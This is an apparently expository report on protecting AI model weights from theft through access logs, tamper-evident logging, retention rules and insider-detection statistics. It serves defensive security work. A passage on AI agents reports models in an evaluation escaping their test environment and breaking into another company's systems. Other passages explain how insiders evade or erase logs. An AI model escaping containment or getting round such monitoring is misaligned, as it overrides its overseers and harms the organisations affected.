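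Network flow logs can record the transfer of stolen weights out of the cluster. A flow log lists the two addresses, ports, times and number of bytes for each connection, but not the contents. It could show that a machine sent 250 GB, the size of a four-bit copy of the example model, to an outside address, but not that the data was a model. *eBPF for Security Monitoring* (rahalkar.dev, 2026) points out that network taps also don't identify which program sent the data, and that they can't reveal the contents of encrypted traffic. An investigator needs the machine's own records for that information.

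The laboratory has to collect flow logs from its management networks as well as its main network. Administrators use management networks to control machines remotely, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, warns that weights could also leave through them. These networks normally carry little traffic, so a large transfer should be easy to spot if the laboratory logs it.

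The fast links between GPUs are harder to monitor. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) found that they have no points where security equipment could inspect traffic, and that ordinary monitoring may not cope with their speed. This affects reinforcement learning systems that send new weights over these links straight from training machines to inference machines. The practical alternative is for the training software to log the version of the weights and the receiving machines for every transfer. The laboratory can then compare those machines with the scheduler's list for the job.

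### Following one read back to a person

The records overlap less than one might hope:

| Record | File | Account | Machine or address | Bytes read or sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre changelog | Yes, as a code | User number | Address of the reading machine | No |
| Lustre jobstats | No | Job tag | Only if the tag includes it | Yes |
| Linux file watch | Yes | Yes | The machine itself | No |
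| Slurm job record | No | Yes | Machines the job used | Sometimes |
| Kubernetes audit log | No | Yes | Address of the request | No |
| Login log | No | Yes | Login address | No |
| Network flow log | No | No | Both ends of the connection | Yes |

To learn who read a file and from where, an investigator has to join several of them. Suppose somebody at the example laboratory asks who opened the main model's weights in the middle of the night. The search might run like this (all values are invented):

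| Record | What it contains | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre changelog | At 02:14:33, user 7001 at 10.30.8.21 opened part 41 of `step-90000` | The file, the user number and an address |
| List of machines | On that date, 10.30.8.21 belonged to `gpu-0821` | The machine |
| Slurm | Job 88213 ran on `gpu-0821` from 02:13:50 to 02:41:10 for `jortiz`, who submitted it at 02:13:12 | The job and the account |
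| Audit log of the login machine | At 02:13:12, `jortiz` ran Slurm's submit command in session 5127 | The login session |
| Login log | Session 5127 began at 01:58:02 from 10.9.3.44 | The login address |

If 10.9.3.44 is an address on the laboratory's private network, one more lookup gives the laptop that was using it.

The link between the job and the login session is the easiest to lose, because Slurm doesn't record the session. If Ortiz had two sessions open, one from the office and one from an unfamiliar address, the job record alone wouldn't show which of them submitted the job. Here the login machine's audit log shows which one it was, because the administrator had set the log to record commands.

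A join can fail because clocks drift apart, a network address moves to a new machine, or several jobs share one machine. If each of the four joins from file to login address worked for 95% of reads, and the failures were independent, investigators could trace only about 81% of reads all the way (0.95⁴). A laboratory can measure its own figure by picking a hundred recent reads at random and trying to trace them. Doing this in advance seems much better than discovering the gaps during an investigation.

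Passing the job's identity to storage removes some of the guesswork about which job made a read. Lustre can attach the Slurm job number to each request, and so can the network storage software described in VAST Data's *Job-ID Tagging*. Evans, an engineer at the supercomputer maker Cray, reported that looking up the job number for each operation noticeably slowed Lustre, and proposed caching the number for each program. VAST Data's software keeps a similar cache, which holds 1,024 programs by default.

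The user controls the job number, as with the labels on requests to Google's storage, because it comes from the settings of the program making the request. Slurm's own record of which jobs were on that machine at the time provides a check on the number.

### Shared accounts, root and containers

These records identify a person only if `jortiz` is one person's account. An evaluation team of twelve may run everything under a single service account, in which case the file system, the machine and Slurm all record the same name. Adding more logs doesn't show which team member read the weights, because each log would record the same account.

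A cluster should let people submit jobs only under their own names, even if the job then uses a service account to reach the weights. Automated jobs need an owner as well. A nightly evaluation can run without anyone logging in, but its record should point to the code change that created it and the person who approved that change.

With short-lived personal credentials, an employee signs in using multi-factor authentication and receives a certificate that names them and expires the same day, instead of keeping a permanent key on a laptop. The login log then contains the person's name, and a stolen certificate soon stops working. The log still can't prove who was at the keyboard, although a physical security key makes it less likely that someone else signed in.

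An administrator who switches to root appears as root in ordinary records. Linux's audit system also stores a login user ID, which it sets when the person signs in and normally keeps when they switch accounts. This identifies the person only if they first log in as themselves, so the laboratory should block direct root logins.

Someone with root access on a cluster machine can also make the shared file system's log less reliable. In a basic Lustre setup, the server accepts the user number that the machine sends, and root on that machine can act under other users' numbers. The machine's address is therefore stronger evidence than the user number. Kerberos, which makes users prove their identity cryptographically, makes the user number more reliable evidence, and giving fewer people root access makes both more reliable.

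Containers can obscure who ran a program in two ways. Programs inside them often run under a generic user number such as 0 or 1000, regardless of who started them. And because a background service starts the container, the container often doesn't inherit the login user number of the person who requested it. To recover the name, an investigator has to match the container's ID in the machine's log to the Kubernetes request that created it, so the machine's log needs to include that ID. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* describes a research system that audits each container separately. The system extends Linux's eBPF framework, and Sekar and colleagues note that a tool built on the extended version needs a modified kernel, which many operators would be reluctant to install.

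The most thorough remedy is to end standing access, so that nobody can read the weights by default. Ortiz would request access to one checkpoint for four hours and give a reason, a colleague would approve the request, and the permission would expire automatically. This slows research a little, and people will complain. But it records the purpose of each read, which the logs don't. Any read without a matching approval is then worth investigating, whatever account it came from.

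### When an AI agent does the reading

Employees increasingly hand work to AI agents, which write code, submit jobs and inspect the results by themselves. An agent that Ortiz starts in a terminal normally runs with Ortiz's user number, session and keys. If it opens a checkpoint at 02:14, every record described above attributes the read to Ortiz, even if Ortiz was asleep at the time.

The login address and account are correct in that case, but the log doesn't show whether a person or a program chose to open the file. An investigator needs to know this to tell whether an employee stole the weights, an agent went beyond its task, or an outsider manipulated the agent.

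An August 2026 report from OpenAI shows what good records can recover and where they fall short. In July, models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators rebuilt a timeline, accurate to the minute, that starts on April 20, three months before the alert that triggered the main response. That alert was for unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to an internal software-package service, and staff later connected it to the evaluation.

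Many of the research workloads had used the same credential for that service, so the credential alone couldn't distinguish one agent from another. OpenAI still attributes many individual actions to agents running a particular model. Its investigators had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions from the evaluation runs, which probably supplied much of the identifying information that the shared credential lacked. The company has since removed that credential from new research workloads and is adding sensors on individual machines. Its records of its own model copies were also incomplete. Six days after it reported shutting down the affected family of models, it found another checkpoint from that family, which had little traffic.

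A laboratory can avoid much of this reconstruction by giving every agent its own identity, linked to the person who started it. Ortiz's agent might run as `agent-jortiz`, with its own user number and short-lived credentials. Lustre would then log the agent's file opens separately from Ortiz's, without any change to the file system. The agent's account must not be able to read Ortiz's keys, because the agent could then use them to act as Ortiz.

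The logs also have to identify the agent after it submits a job. On one machine, an investigator can often trace a program back through the programs that started it, but this doesn't work for Slurm jobs because Slurm launches them itself. Slurm's job record has a comment field that only an administrator or Slurm's own account can set. The laboratory's submission software could write the agent's run number there, where the agent can't change it. For work outside the scheduler, newer versions of Lustre can give each login session its own job tag, so an agent's session can be tagged differently from its owner's.

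The run number should lead to a transcript of the agent's instructions and commands, stored where the agent can't edit it, so that an investigator can check whether Ortiz asked for the checkpoint or the agent opened it on its own initiative. If an agent starts other agents, each needs a run number that points to its parent, or the audit trail will end at the agent that opened the file.

If Ortiz has approval to read one checkpoint for four hours, the simplest design lets the agent use that approval too. A separate approval for the agent is safer, because it can cover fewer files and end when the task does. Reviewers can also use it to see more precisely what the agent was supposed to read.

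## How are the logs protected from tampering, and how long are they kept?

Access logs offer the least protection against administrators, because an administrator who can read the weights can often also edit the log of who read them, or switch it off. Cloud administrators tend to have permission to do almost anything in the accounts they run, including changing what CloudTrail records and deleting the log files it has delivered.

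In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, misused his administrative access to download gigabytes of company data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023). He then altered log retention policies to hide the theft and changed session names to make colleagues look responsible. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, he set a rule on the S3 bucket that held the CloudTrail logs so that they were deleted after one day.

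A deletion rule like Sharp's is easy to overlook because AWS recommends one for log buckets, so that old entries don't add to the cost of every search. Only the number of days in Sharp's rule was unusual.

### Separate accounts and separate people

The simplest defence is to keep the log where the people it covers can't reach it. The example laboratory could have CloudTrail deliver its files to a second cloud account, run by a security team that has no access to the weights. An administrator of the weights account could still steal a checkpoint but couldn't delete the log entries afterwards, so stealing a checkpoint and erasing the evidence from the log would take two people.

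This arrangement fails if one person has power over both accounts. In most companies, somebody controls the central account that owns all the others, or the login system that verifies users' identities. The laboratory can require two people to act together to use the credentials for either one. A small laboratory may not have enough staff for a separate team, so it could pay an outside firm to hold the log account. The separation also has to extend to investigations, since Sharp worked on the team that responded to his own theft.

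A separate log account protects entries that have already arrived, but an administrator may still be able to stop new ones at the source. AWS lets a company's central account create a trail that covers every account and that the individual accounts can't change, which removes most of that power. The laboratory should also set an alarm on these changes:

- stopping or deleting a trail
- removing data events from a trail
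- changing the log bucket's permissions or deletion rule
- disabling the key that encrypts the logs

CloudTrail records these changes by default, and they are rare enough for a person to check every one. The alarm has to reach someone outside the team that can make the changes.

Logging can also stop without anyone changing a setting, for example when a log collector crashes. To detect this, a scheduled job creates a test entry every ten minutes by reading a small file in each weights bucket, and a program in the log account checks that the entry arrives. Copying the main model takes about 13 minutes, so an insider who switched off logging for the whole copy would block at least one test entry. Hourly tests would catch a gap of that length only about 22% of the time. Copying a four-bit version takes just over three minutes, and even tests every ten minutes would catch only about a third of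 gaps that short.

An insider who knows about the tests can get around them by stopping the log just after a test or by excluding a single folder from the log. Running the tests at irregular times and putting a test file in every folder make this harder, but the laboratory still needs the alarm on logging settings.

The cloud bill provides a crude independent check on the logs, because AWS charges for requests and can report how many each bucket received, and the administrators of the weights account can't edit that count. Comparing the count against the logs would reveal several days of missing entries, but could easily miss a single copy of the weights, which takes 15,625 requests, or 0.003% of the roughly 495 million that the laboratory's weights buckets serve in a month. The comparison works much better for a bucket that people rarely open.

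In August 2026 CISA published a Logging Reference Architecture, a guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the guide's self-assessment covers whether an agency can detect when its logging has degraded. CISA also wants agencies to treat logging infrastructure as security-critical, because an attacker who controls it can prevent detection and corrupt evidence.

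### Storage with a time lock

Append-only storage prevents everyone, including the security team, from deleting logs. S3's version, Object Lock, has two modes that give very different levels of protection.

In governance mode, a user with a special permission can remove the lock. The request must include an instruction to bypass the lock, but AWS warns that its web console includes that instruction by default. An administrator with this permission can therefore delete a locked log from the console just as they would an unlocked one.

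In AWS's compliance mode, nobody can overwrite or delete the file until the retention period ends, not even the account's root user. Users with the right permission can extend the period, but nobody can shorten it. If Ubiquiti had locked its logs this way, a one-day deletion rule like Sharp's could not have removed them.

The one way around compliance mode is to delete the whole AWS account, which also deletes the locked files, as AWS notes on its storage blog. Anyone who can close the log account can therefore erase the log, so the laboratory should give that right to very few people. A second copy in another account would survive the deletion. Mistakes in compliance mode are also permanent, so it makes sense to test the settings in governance mode first.

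The lock takes effect only once a file reaches the bucket, and it preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash chain doesn't prevent changes to a log, but it makes them detectable. Changing a single character of an entry completely changes its hash, or fingerprint, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

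| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, `nightly-eval` read `step-80000` | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 02:14, `jortiz` read `step-90000` | 3fa1 | 9c4e |
| 3 | 02:20, `nightly-eval` read `step-80000` | 9c4e | e58b |

Suppose an administrator changes `jortiz` to `nightly-eval` in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 71d0. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, 9c4e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because entry 3 then follows entry 1, whose hash is 3fa1.

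A careful administrator would then put 71d0 into entry 3. That also changes the hash of entry 3, from e58b to perhaps 06af, and makes the chain consistent again. The log alone would show no sign of tampering, but anyone who had written down e58b beforehand would know that it had changed.

The protection therefore depends on keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. Without that copy, an administrator could also delete the most recent entries undetected, because the shorter chain would still be valid. A hash contains no readable information about the log, so the laboratory could send one to its auditors every hour or publish it. Entries added since the last copy could still be edited undetected until the next one is sent.

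### CloudTrail's signed digests

According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers, and every hour it delivers a digest file that lists the hashes for the past hour. It signs each digest with a private key that AWS holds. Each digest includes the signature of the previous one, which links the digests in a chain.

An administrator who edits a CloudTrail log file can't produce a matching digest without AWS's key. CloudTrail delivers a digest every hour, even when there is no activity, so inactivity doesn't explain a missing digest.

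According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for new trails created in the web console, but an administrator using the command-line tool has to add an option to enable it. Laboratories usually set up their cloud accounts with scripts, so it is worth checking whether validation is on.

Somebody has to run a validation command to check the logs against the digests, because switching on the digests doesn't do this automatically. The command starts from the latest digest, works backwards, and reports any period it can't validate. The security team could schedule it to run daily. It works only on files that are still where CloudTrail delivered them, so a laboratory that moves its logs to another bucket needs its own validation tool.

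CloudTrail also stops creating digests when logging stops. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives an example in which an administrator disables validation at noon on January 2 and re-enables it at noon on January 10. CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files from those eight days. It then starts a new chain, and the first digest file in that chain has empty fields for the previous digest. Such a file should trigger an alarm whenever it appears on a trail that is already running.

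If the administrator stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the command to stop. That leaves evidence of who stopped logging, but not of what happened next. A misconfigured bucket can also break the chain by blocking digests, which CloudTrail may later deliver out of order, so a reviewer should check for delivery errors before suspecting tampering.

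### Keys that the machine forgets

AWS doesn't sign the logs that the cluster's own machines write. A machine could sign its own logs, but an intruder who takes control of it also gets the signing key and can rewrite every entry. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes a way to protect the entries written before the takeover.

The machine begins with a secret key, *A*₀, and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it then does the following:

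1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which produces a value *Y*ⱼ that depends on every entry so far.
2. It uses the current key *A*ⱼ to compute an authentication code for *Y*ⱼ. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.

Because nobody can run a hash backwards, an intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only *A*₅₀₁ and can't use it to forge entry 500 or any earlier one. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key in turn and check every code. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from *A*ⱼ, so the intruder can't read old entries to find out what the machine had recorded about the break-in.

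The paper acknowledges that intruders who control the machine can make it log whatever they want. They can also delete old entries, and the scheme guarantees only that the trusted machine will detect this when it next receives the log. The trusted machine knows every key and could forge the whole log, so the separate security team should run it.

Schneier and Kelsey add that the evolving-key scheme is useful only when the logging machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to the trusted machine. With such a connection, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. A compute cluster normally has this connection, so sending entries out immediately is the better main defence there. Evolving keys add protection for entries not yet sent, including those on a machine that has lost its network connection.

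The scheme also does little against an administrator who already has root access when the log begins. That person can save *A*₀ before the machine erases it and then rewrite any entry that hasn't yet left the machine. The scheme works better against an outsider who breaks in later.

### Trees and short proofs

Checking a hash chain between two points means processing every entry between them. This is fine for a security team that has the whole log, but awkward for an outside auditor who wants to confirm that one entry is still there. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), replaced the chain with a tree.

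If a log has four entries, the logging system hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4). It then hashes the two pair values together to get a single root hash, which it signs and hands out. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the system sends the auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, and combines that with the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. If the final hash matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log and unaltered, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing the other three entries.

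Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to a proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The example laboratory's weights buckets produce about 6 billion entries a year. With 32-byte hashes, a proof for one entry in a year's log needs 33 hashes, or about 1 KB not counting any extra information, while a chain would need 95 GB on average.

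A second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing the old entries. A dishonest logging system could still keep two versions of the log and sign both, so auditors have to compare the root hashes they receive, or the system has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

Processing speed and storage are not much of an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core of the time, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. The laboratory averages about 190 entries a second, although 1,000 servers loading the model at once would create a backlog. The prototype's tree took up 13.6 GB for 80 million entries, so the laboratory's would grow by about 84 GB a month.

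A hash tree is probably unnecessary if only the laboratory's own staff will check the log, since CloudTrail's hourly digests already form a chain of only 8,760 links a year. It becomes worthwhile if a government or outside assessor wants regular proof without receiving a full record of what every employee reads. Somebody also has to ask for the proofs, because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, a log that nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, whatever its structure.

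### One-way links

A laboratory with its own data centre can send its logs to a separate network through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. The link is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Because no data comes back, an intruder who controls the entire cluster can't use the link to log in to the log server, or to send it a command and read the reply.

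A data diode carries data in only one direction, so the log server can't acknowledge the entries it receives. Snare, which sells logging software, warns that losses in transit go unnoticed without acknowledgements, buffering and a check on the usual volume. The sender can compensate for the missing acknowledgements by sending everything twice and numbering its entries, so that the server can detect losses from gaps in the numbers.

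The diode also doesn't protect the log from the people who run the receiving network. Crosby and Wallach similarly noted that the security of "write only" storage appliances depends on the appliance operating correctly. A diode works best with separate staff and a hash chain.

### Reads that never became entries

All these methods protect an entry only after it is written, so they do not prove that every read was logged. An administrator with root access can stop a machine's audit program, copy a checkpoint from the local disk, and restart the program. The log will still have an unbroken hash chain and valid signatures, even though it has no record of the checkpoint being read.

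Gigamon's *Comments on Draft NIST Special Publication 800-92r1* argued that the integrity controls in the US government's earlier logging rules mainly protect the logging platform, not the components that generate the logs, and so create a false sense of security. Gigamon sells network monitoring and would like customers to use it as an alternative source, but the criticism is sound.

The best remedy is a second record from a system the insider doesn't control, such as the encryption key's log for a bucket or the network's flow log for a cluster machine. The insider would then have to suppress the right entries in both places at the same time.

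### How long thefts go unnoticed

A protected log is useful only if it still exists when somebody needs it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, among incidents investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who become insiders by getting hired under false identities. Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

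A company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have lost the records from the start of more than half of the espionage and IT-worker cases. Kutscher therefore recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Even a one-year log would miss roughly the first month of a 400-day intrusion, including the initial break-in.

These figures probably understate how long a theft of model weights could go undetected. They cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and the intruder was often still active when detected. A thief who copies the weights once leaves nothing running to detect, so the first sign may be a suspiciously similar model from a competitor a year later.

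### What the rules require

Until recently, the strictest widely known standard was M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. To comply with it, Cloud.gov, a hosting service for federal agencies, kept logs in active storage for 12 months and in cold storage for another 18 (Cloud.gov, *M-21-31 compliance*). Many security guides still cite the memorandum, but OMB rescinded it on May 22, 2026, in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14). OMB had concluded that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Cloud.gov's *Retention policy* now sets shorter periods.

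| Rule | Whom it covers | Searchable at once | Kept in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-14 | US federal civilian agencies | 6 months | 12 months |
| M-21-31 (rescinded) | US federal civilian agencies | 12 months | 30 months |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment cards | 3 months | 12 months |
| CIS Controls | Anyone who adopts them | No period set | 90 days |

The figures for PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, come from the standard itself. The figure for the CIS Controls, a voluntary list of security measures, comes from a summary by Tech Jack Solutions. All are minimums, and none was written with model weights in mind.

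M-26-14 is less clear than the table suggests about how long logs must stay searchable. OMB's minimum requirements include six months, but its scale for grading agencies requires six months only at the top level. The level that agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's guide requires three months.

For logs of weight reads, 12 months looks like a reasonable minimum, though the old 30-month period looks closer to what the incident figures justify. OMB objected to keeping everything an agency logs for longer, and the reads of one laboratory's weights are a small fraction of that volume.

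### Storage for the example laboratory

Compressed, a month of the laboratory's entries takes up between 75 and 150 GB. At Amazon's usual price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month for standard storage, the cost of keeping them is:

| Kept for | Entries | Compressed size | Monthly cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.5 billion | 0.2 to 0.45 TB | $10 |
| 12 months | 5.9 billion | 0.9 to 1.8 TB | $41 |
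| 30 months | 14.9 billion | 2.3 to 4.5 TB | $104 |

The cluster's file system adds very little log data. If all 1,000 servers open the model's files once a day, Lustre's changelog grows by about 1.5 GB a month. Network flow logs and recordings of administrators' sessions can take far more space, so the laboratory may have to keep some of them for less time.

Companies usually save money by moving older logs to an archive. OMB calls a log searchable if analysts can use it immediately, and retrievable if they first have to take a step such as restoring it from cold storage. Amazon's cheapest archive costs about a twentieth as much as standard storage, and restoring a file from it normally takes up to 12 hours. That delay hardly matters when investigating something that happened a year ago, but it is too long when a theft may still be under way.

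Archiving the weights log saves less than $100 a month, even over 30 months, so the laboratory might as well keep all of it searchable. It should also keep CloudTrail's original files, not just the copy in its analysis software. Help Net Security reports that CISA warns against relying on that copy, because processing during import can discard details an investigator later needs.

The retention periods of different records also have to match. Tracing a read on the cluster requires joining several records, so the full trail lasts only until the first of them is deleted. If the laboratory keeps the file system's log for 30 months but the job records for only six months, an investigator may be able to trace a year-old read only to a shared service account.

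### Legal holds

Sometimes a company has to stop its normal deletions because it expects a lawsuit or an investigation. In S3, it can put a legal hold on a file, which blocks deletion until somebody with the right permission removes the hold. AWS suggests a hold whenever customers don't know how long they will need the data.

Any suspected theft of weights should trigger a hold on log deletion the same day. The hold needs to cover the cluster's records as well as the bucket's, since the cluster's are often kept for the shortest time. An administrator under suspicion must not be able to lift the hold, so it is better to give that permission to the legal team. Agencies at the top level of OMB's grading scale need two separate approvals before they retire any logs, which would be a sensible rule for a laboratory too.

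### The pressure to delete

Data-protection law conflicts with security teams' wish to keep logs for a long time. A log of reads shows when employees work, from which address and on what, so it counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Tech Jack Solutions points out that the law's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), bars an organisation from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

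The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for logs. CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs for between six months and a year, and accepted up to three years in some higher-risk cases. Twelve months would therefore be easy to defend in France. A laboratory that wants 30 months should write down its reasons, such as incidents that went undetected for more than a year, and show that it doesn't use the logs for anything else.

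The example laboratory can also reduce how much personal data it keeps. Nearly all the entries in its log come from servers and training jobs, and many of those identify no one. The few entries about people create most of the privacy problem but account for very little of the storage cost. For these entries, the laboratory could use a staff code such as `u-4821` as the session name and store the list matching codes to names separately. Entries with codes still count as personal data while the list exists, but a reviewer can look for unusual patterns without knowing whose they are.

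Deleting individual entries is harder, because the methods that stop an insider from removing them also stop the laboratory. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that the operator can delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A laboratory could instead make old entries unreadable by encrypting each month's entries with a different key and destroying every copy of that key when the month's retention period ends. The hash chain would stay intact if it covered the encrypted form of each entry, as it does in Schneier and Kelsey's design. This also lets an auditor check the chain without being able to read the entries.

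Once readable logs are under a time lock in compliance mode, nobody can shorten the lock or delete the logs early. If the laboratory locks them for ten years and a regulator then orders it to delete an employee's entries, it can't obey before the lock expires without deleting the whole AWS account. The laboratory should therefore lock logs only for as long as it can justify today, and place a legal hold on the few files it later needs to keep longer.

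## How can reviewers tell a theft from ordinary research?

Even with a complete and well-protected log, reviewers have to find the theft in it. The most obvious sign, a large transfer, is weak evidence by itself. An alarm set at 1 TB would go off every morning when Ortiz, the evaluator, loads the example laboratory's main model.

A higher threshold would stop those false alarms but would also miss the thefts. RAND advises laboratories to assume that a thief will copy only four bits of each weight, and that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The example laboratory would then have to worry about any transfer of 100 GB, which is a tenth of what Ortiz reads in a morning.

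RAND also counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. That advantage applies mainly to data leaving the laboratory. Inside, a thief can load the model in an ordinary job, with a read that looks like any other, then compress it and send out only the smaller copy.

### How rare a theft is

Suppose 200 people can read the weights and each works 250 days a year, which makes 50,000 person-days. A theft takes place on one of them. The laboratory has a detector that judges each person once a day, catches 99% of thefts, and wrongly flags 1% of normal days:

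| | Person-days | Expected alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 | 0.99 |
| Normal work | 49,999 | 500 |

The chance that an alarm indicates a real theft is 0.99 / (0.99 + 500), or about 0.2%. Catching 100% of thefts instead of 99% would hardly change this, because nearly all alarms occur on days without a theft.

For one alarm in ten to be right, the detector could raise only about nine false alarms a year, since 0.99 / (0.99 + 8.9) is 10%. Nine in 49,999 is a false-alarm rate of about 0.018%, about 56 times lower than the original 1%. If thefts happen once a decade, the rate has to be ten times lower still.

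Security researchers call ignoring this arithmetic the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the fallacy as still a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts receive more alarms than they can properly check. It cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

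Some detectors do much better. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's AI detector to be correct. But they graded only some of the alerts, and the detector seems to look for missed steps in incidents that have already raised other alerts, where attacks are far more common than on a random working day. Many of its false alarms came from administrators doing legitimate work that resembled an attack, which would be a problem at an AI laboratory too.

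The 1% detector still has some use. It raises 500 false alarms a year, or two per working day, which one person could check. But that person will see about 500 innocent explanations for every theft, and may be expecting another when a theft occurs.

### Signals that add information

A signal is useful if it occurs much more often in thefts than on normal days. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which the signal multiplies the odds of a theft. The rates below are invented, except that the 1.2% follows from assuming that 30 of the 200 people leave each year:

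| Signal | Normal days with it | Thefts with it | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 TB of reads in the day | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| First read of that model | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Checkpoint outside the person's project | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Last 20 working days before leaving | 1.2% | 40% | 33 |
| Transfer to an unapproved destination | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |

The odds of theft start at 1 to 49,999, and a terabyte of reads barely changes them. If somebody in their last month of employment reads a checkpoint outside their project, the odds rise by a factor of about 500 (15 × 33), but the chance of theft is still only 1%. If the weights then go to an unapproved destination, theft becomes about five times as likely as an innocent explanation.

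Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent, and often they aren't. People who are leaving hand over their work and may open old checkpoints to finish a paper, so reads outside a project are more common in their last month even when no one is stealing. The combined factor should therefore be smaller than 500.

The destination of a copy is the strongest signal because researchers rarely have a reason to send weights somewhere new. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy in advance. A laboratory that follows this advice has a short list of approved destinations, and reviewers can check the network's flow log to see whether data went anywhere else.

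To spot a read outside someone's project, the laboratory needs an up-to-date list of who works on what. Researchers change projects often, so a three-month-old list will produce many false alarms. Approvals for short-term access are a better source, since each already names a person, a checkpoint and a reason.

Flagging first-time access can reveal a theft of any size. It works poorly for individual checkpoints, because a training run keeps producing new ones and everyone's first read of each would be flagged. It works better for whole models or projects, though new employees will still trigger flags in their first weeks.

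The number of distinct checkpoints an account reads is harder to interpret. An outsider using a stolen account may copy every checkpoint they can reach because they don't know which model is best, while an insider usually knows and needs only one. Evaluators routinely load dozens of checkpoints from a single training run to plot its progress, so reading ten checkpoints from ten unrelated projects would be more suspicious than reading fifty from one run.

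Resignations matter because a person who is about to join a competitor has a motive to copy the weights and only a limited time before losing access. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) describes allegations of this kind, which Apple, the employee's next employer, denies. But a careful thief copies the weights before giving notice. When somebody resigns, reviewers should therefore check the previous few months of activity and keep watching until the person's last day, which requires the security team to be told of the resignation promptly.

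Reviewers can catch a slow thief by totaling how much each person reads over several weeks. Someone who takes 10 GB of a four-bit copy each working day finishes in five weeks without ever making a large transfer. A daily alert set at 100 GB would never go off, but the 30-day total would pass 200 GB. RAND recommends adding up suspicious queries to a model across each user's sessions, and across all users at a given time in case an attacker spreads them over many accounts. The same approach should work for reads. Counting the different files each person has read also helps, because 200 reads may cover a whole checkpoint or only repeat one file.

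### Fixed rules, baselines and learned detectors

A fixed rule raises an alarm under a stated condition, such as any read of the main model from outside the laboratory's private connections. Rules work from the first day, and a reviewer can see at once why an alarm went off. But ordinary research keeps triggering them. After a new evaluation job causes ten false alarms, somebody adds an exception for it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, found that such exceptions accumulate and persist. An insider who knows the exceptions could steal the weights through one of them, so each should have an owner and an expiry date.

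RAND's SL4 requires every communication with the protected weights to match one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. Staff then add the new use to the set or treat it as a breach. This suits an inference server, which does the same few things all day. On a research cluster, where people are supposed to try new things, the alerts would probably exhaust everyone, and RAND accepts that the approach may not be feasible for all of an organisation's systems.

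A personal baseline compares people's reads with their own past reads, and it works best on those who usually read the least weight data. Suppose Ortiz reads 1 TB on an average day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 TB. An extra 250 GB is 1.25 standard deviations above the average, and if Ortiz's daily reading follows a bell curve, about one ordinary day in ten is at least that heavy. For a colleague who usually reads 5 GB a day, the same 250 GB would be fifty times the normal amount.

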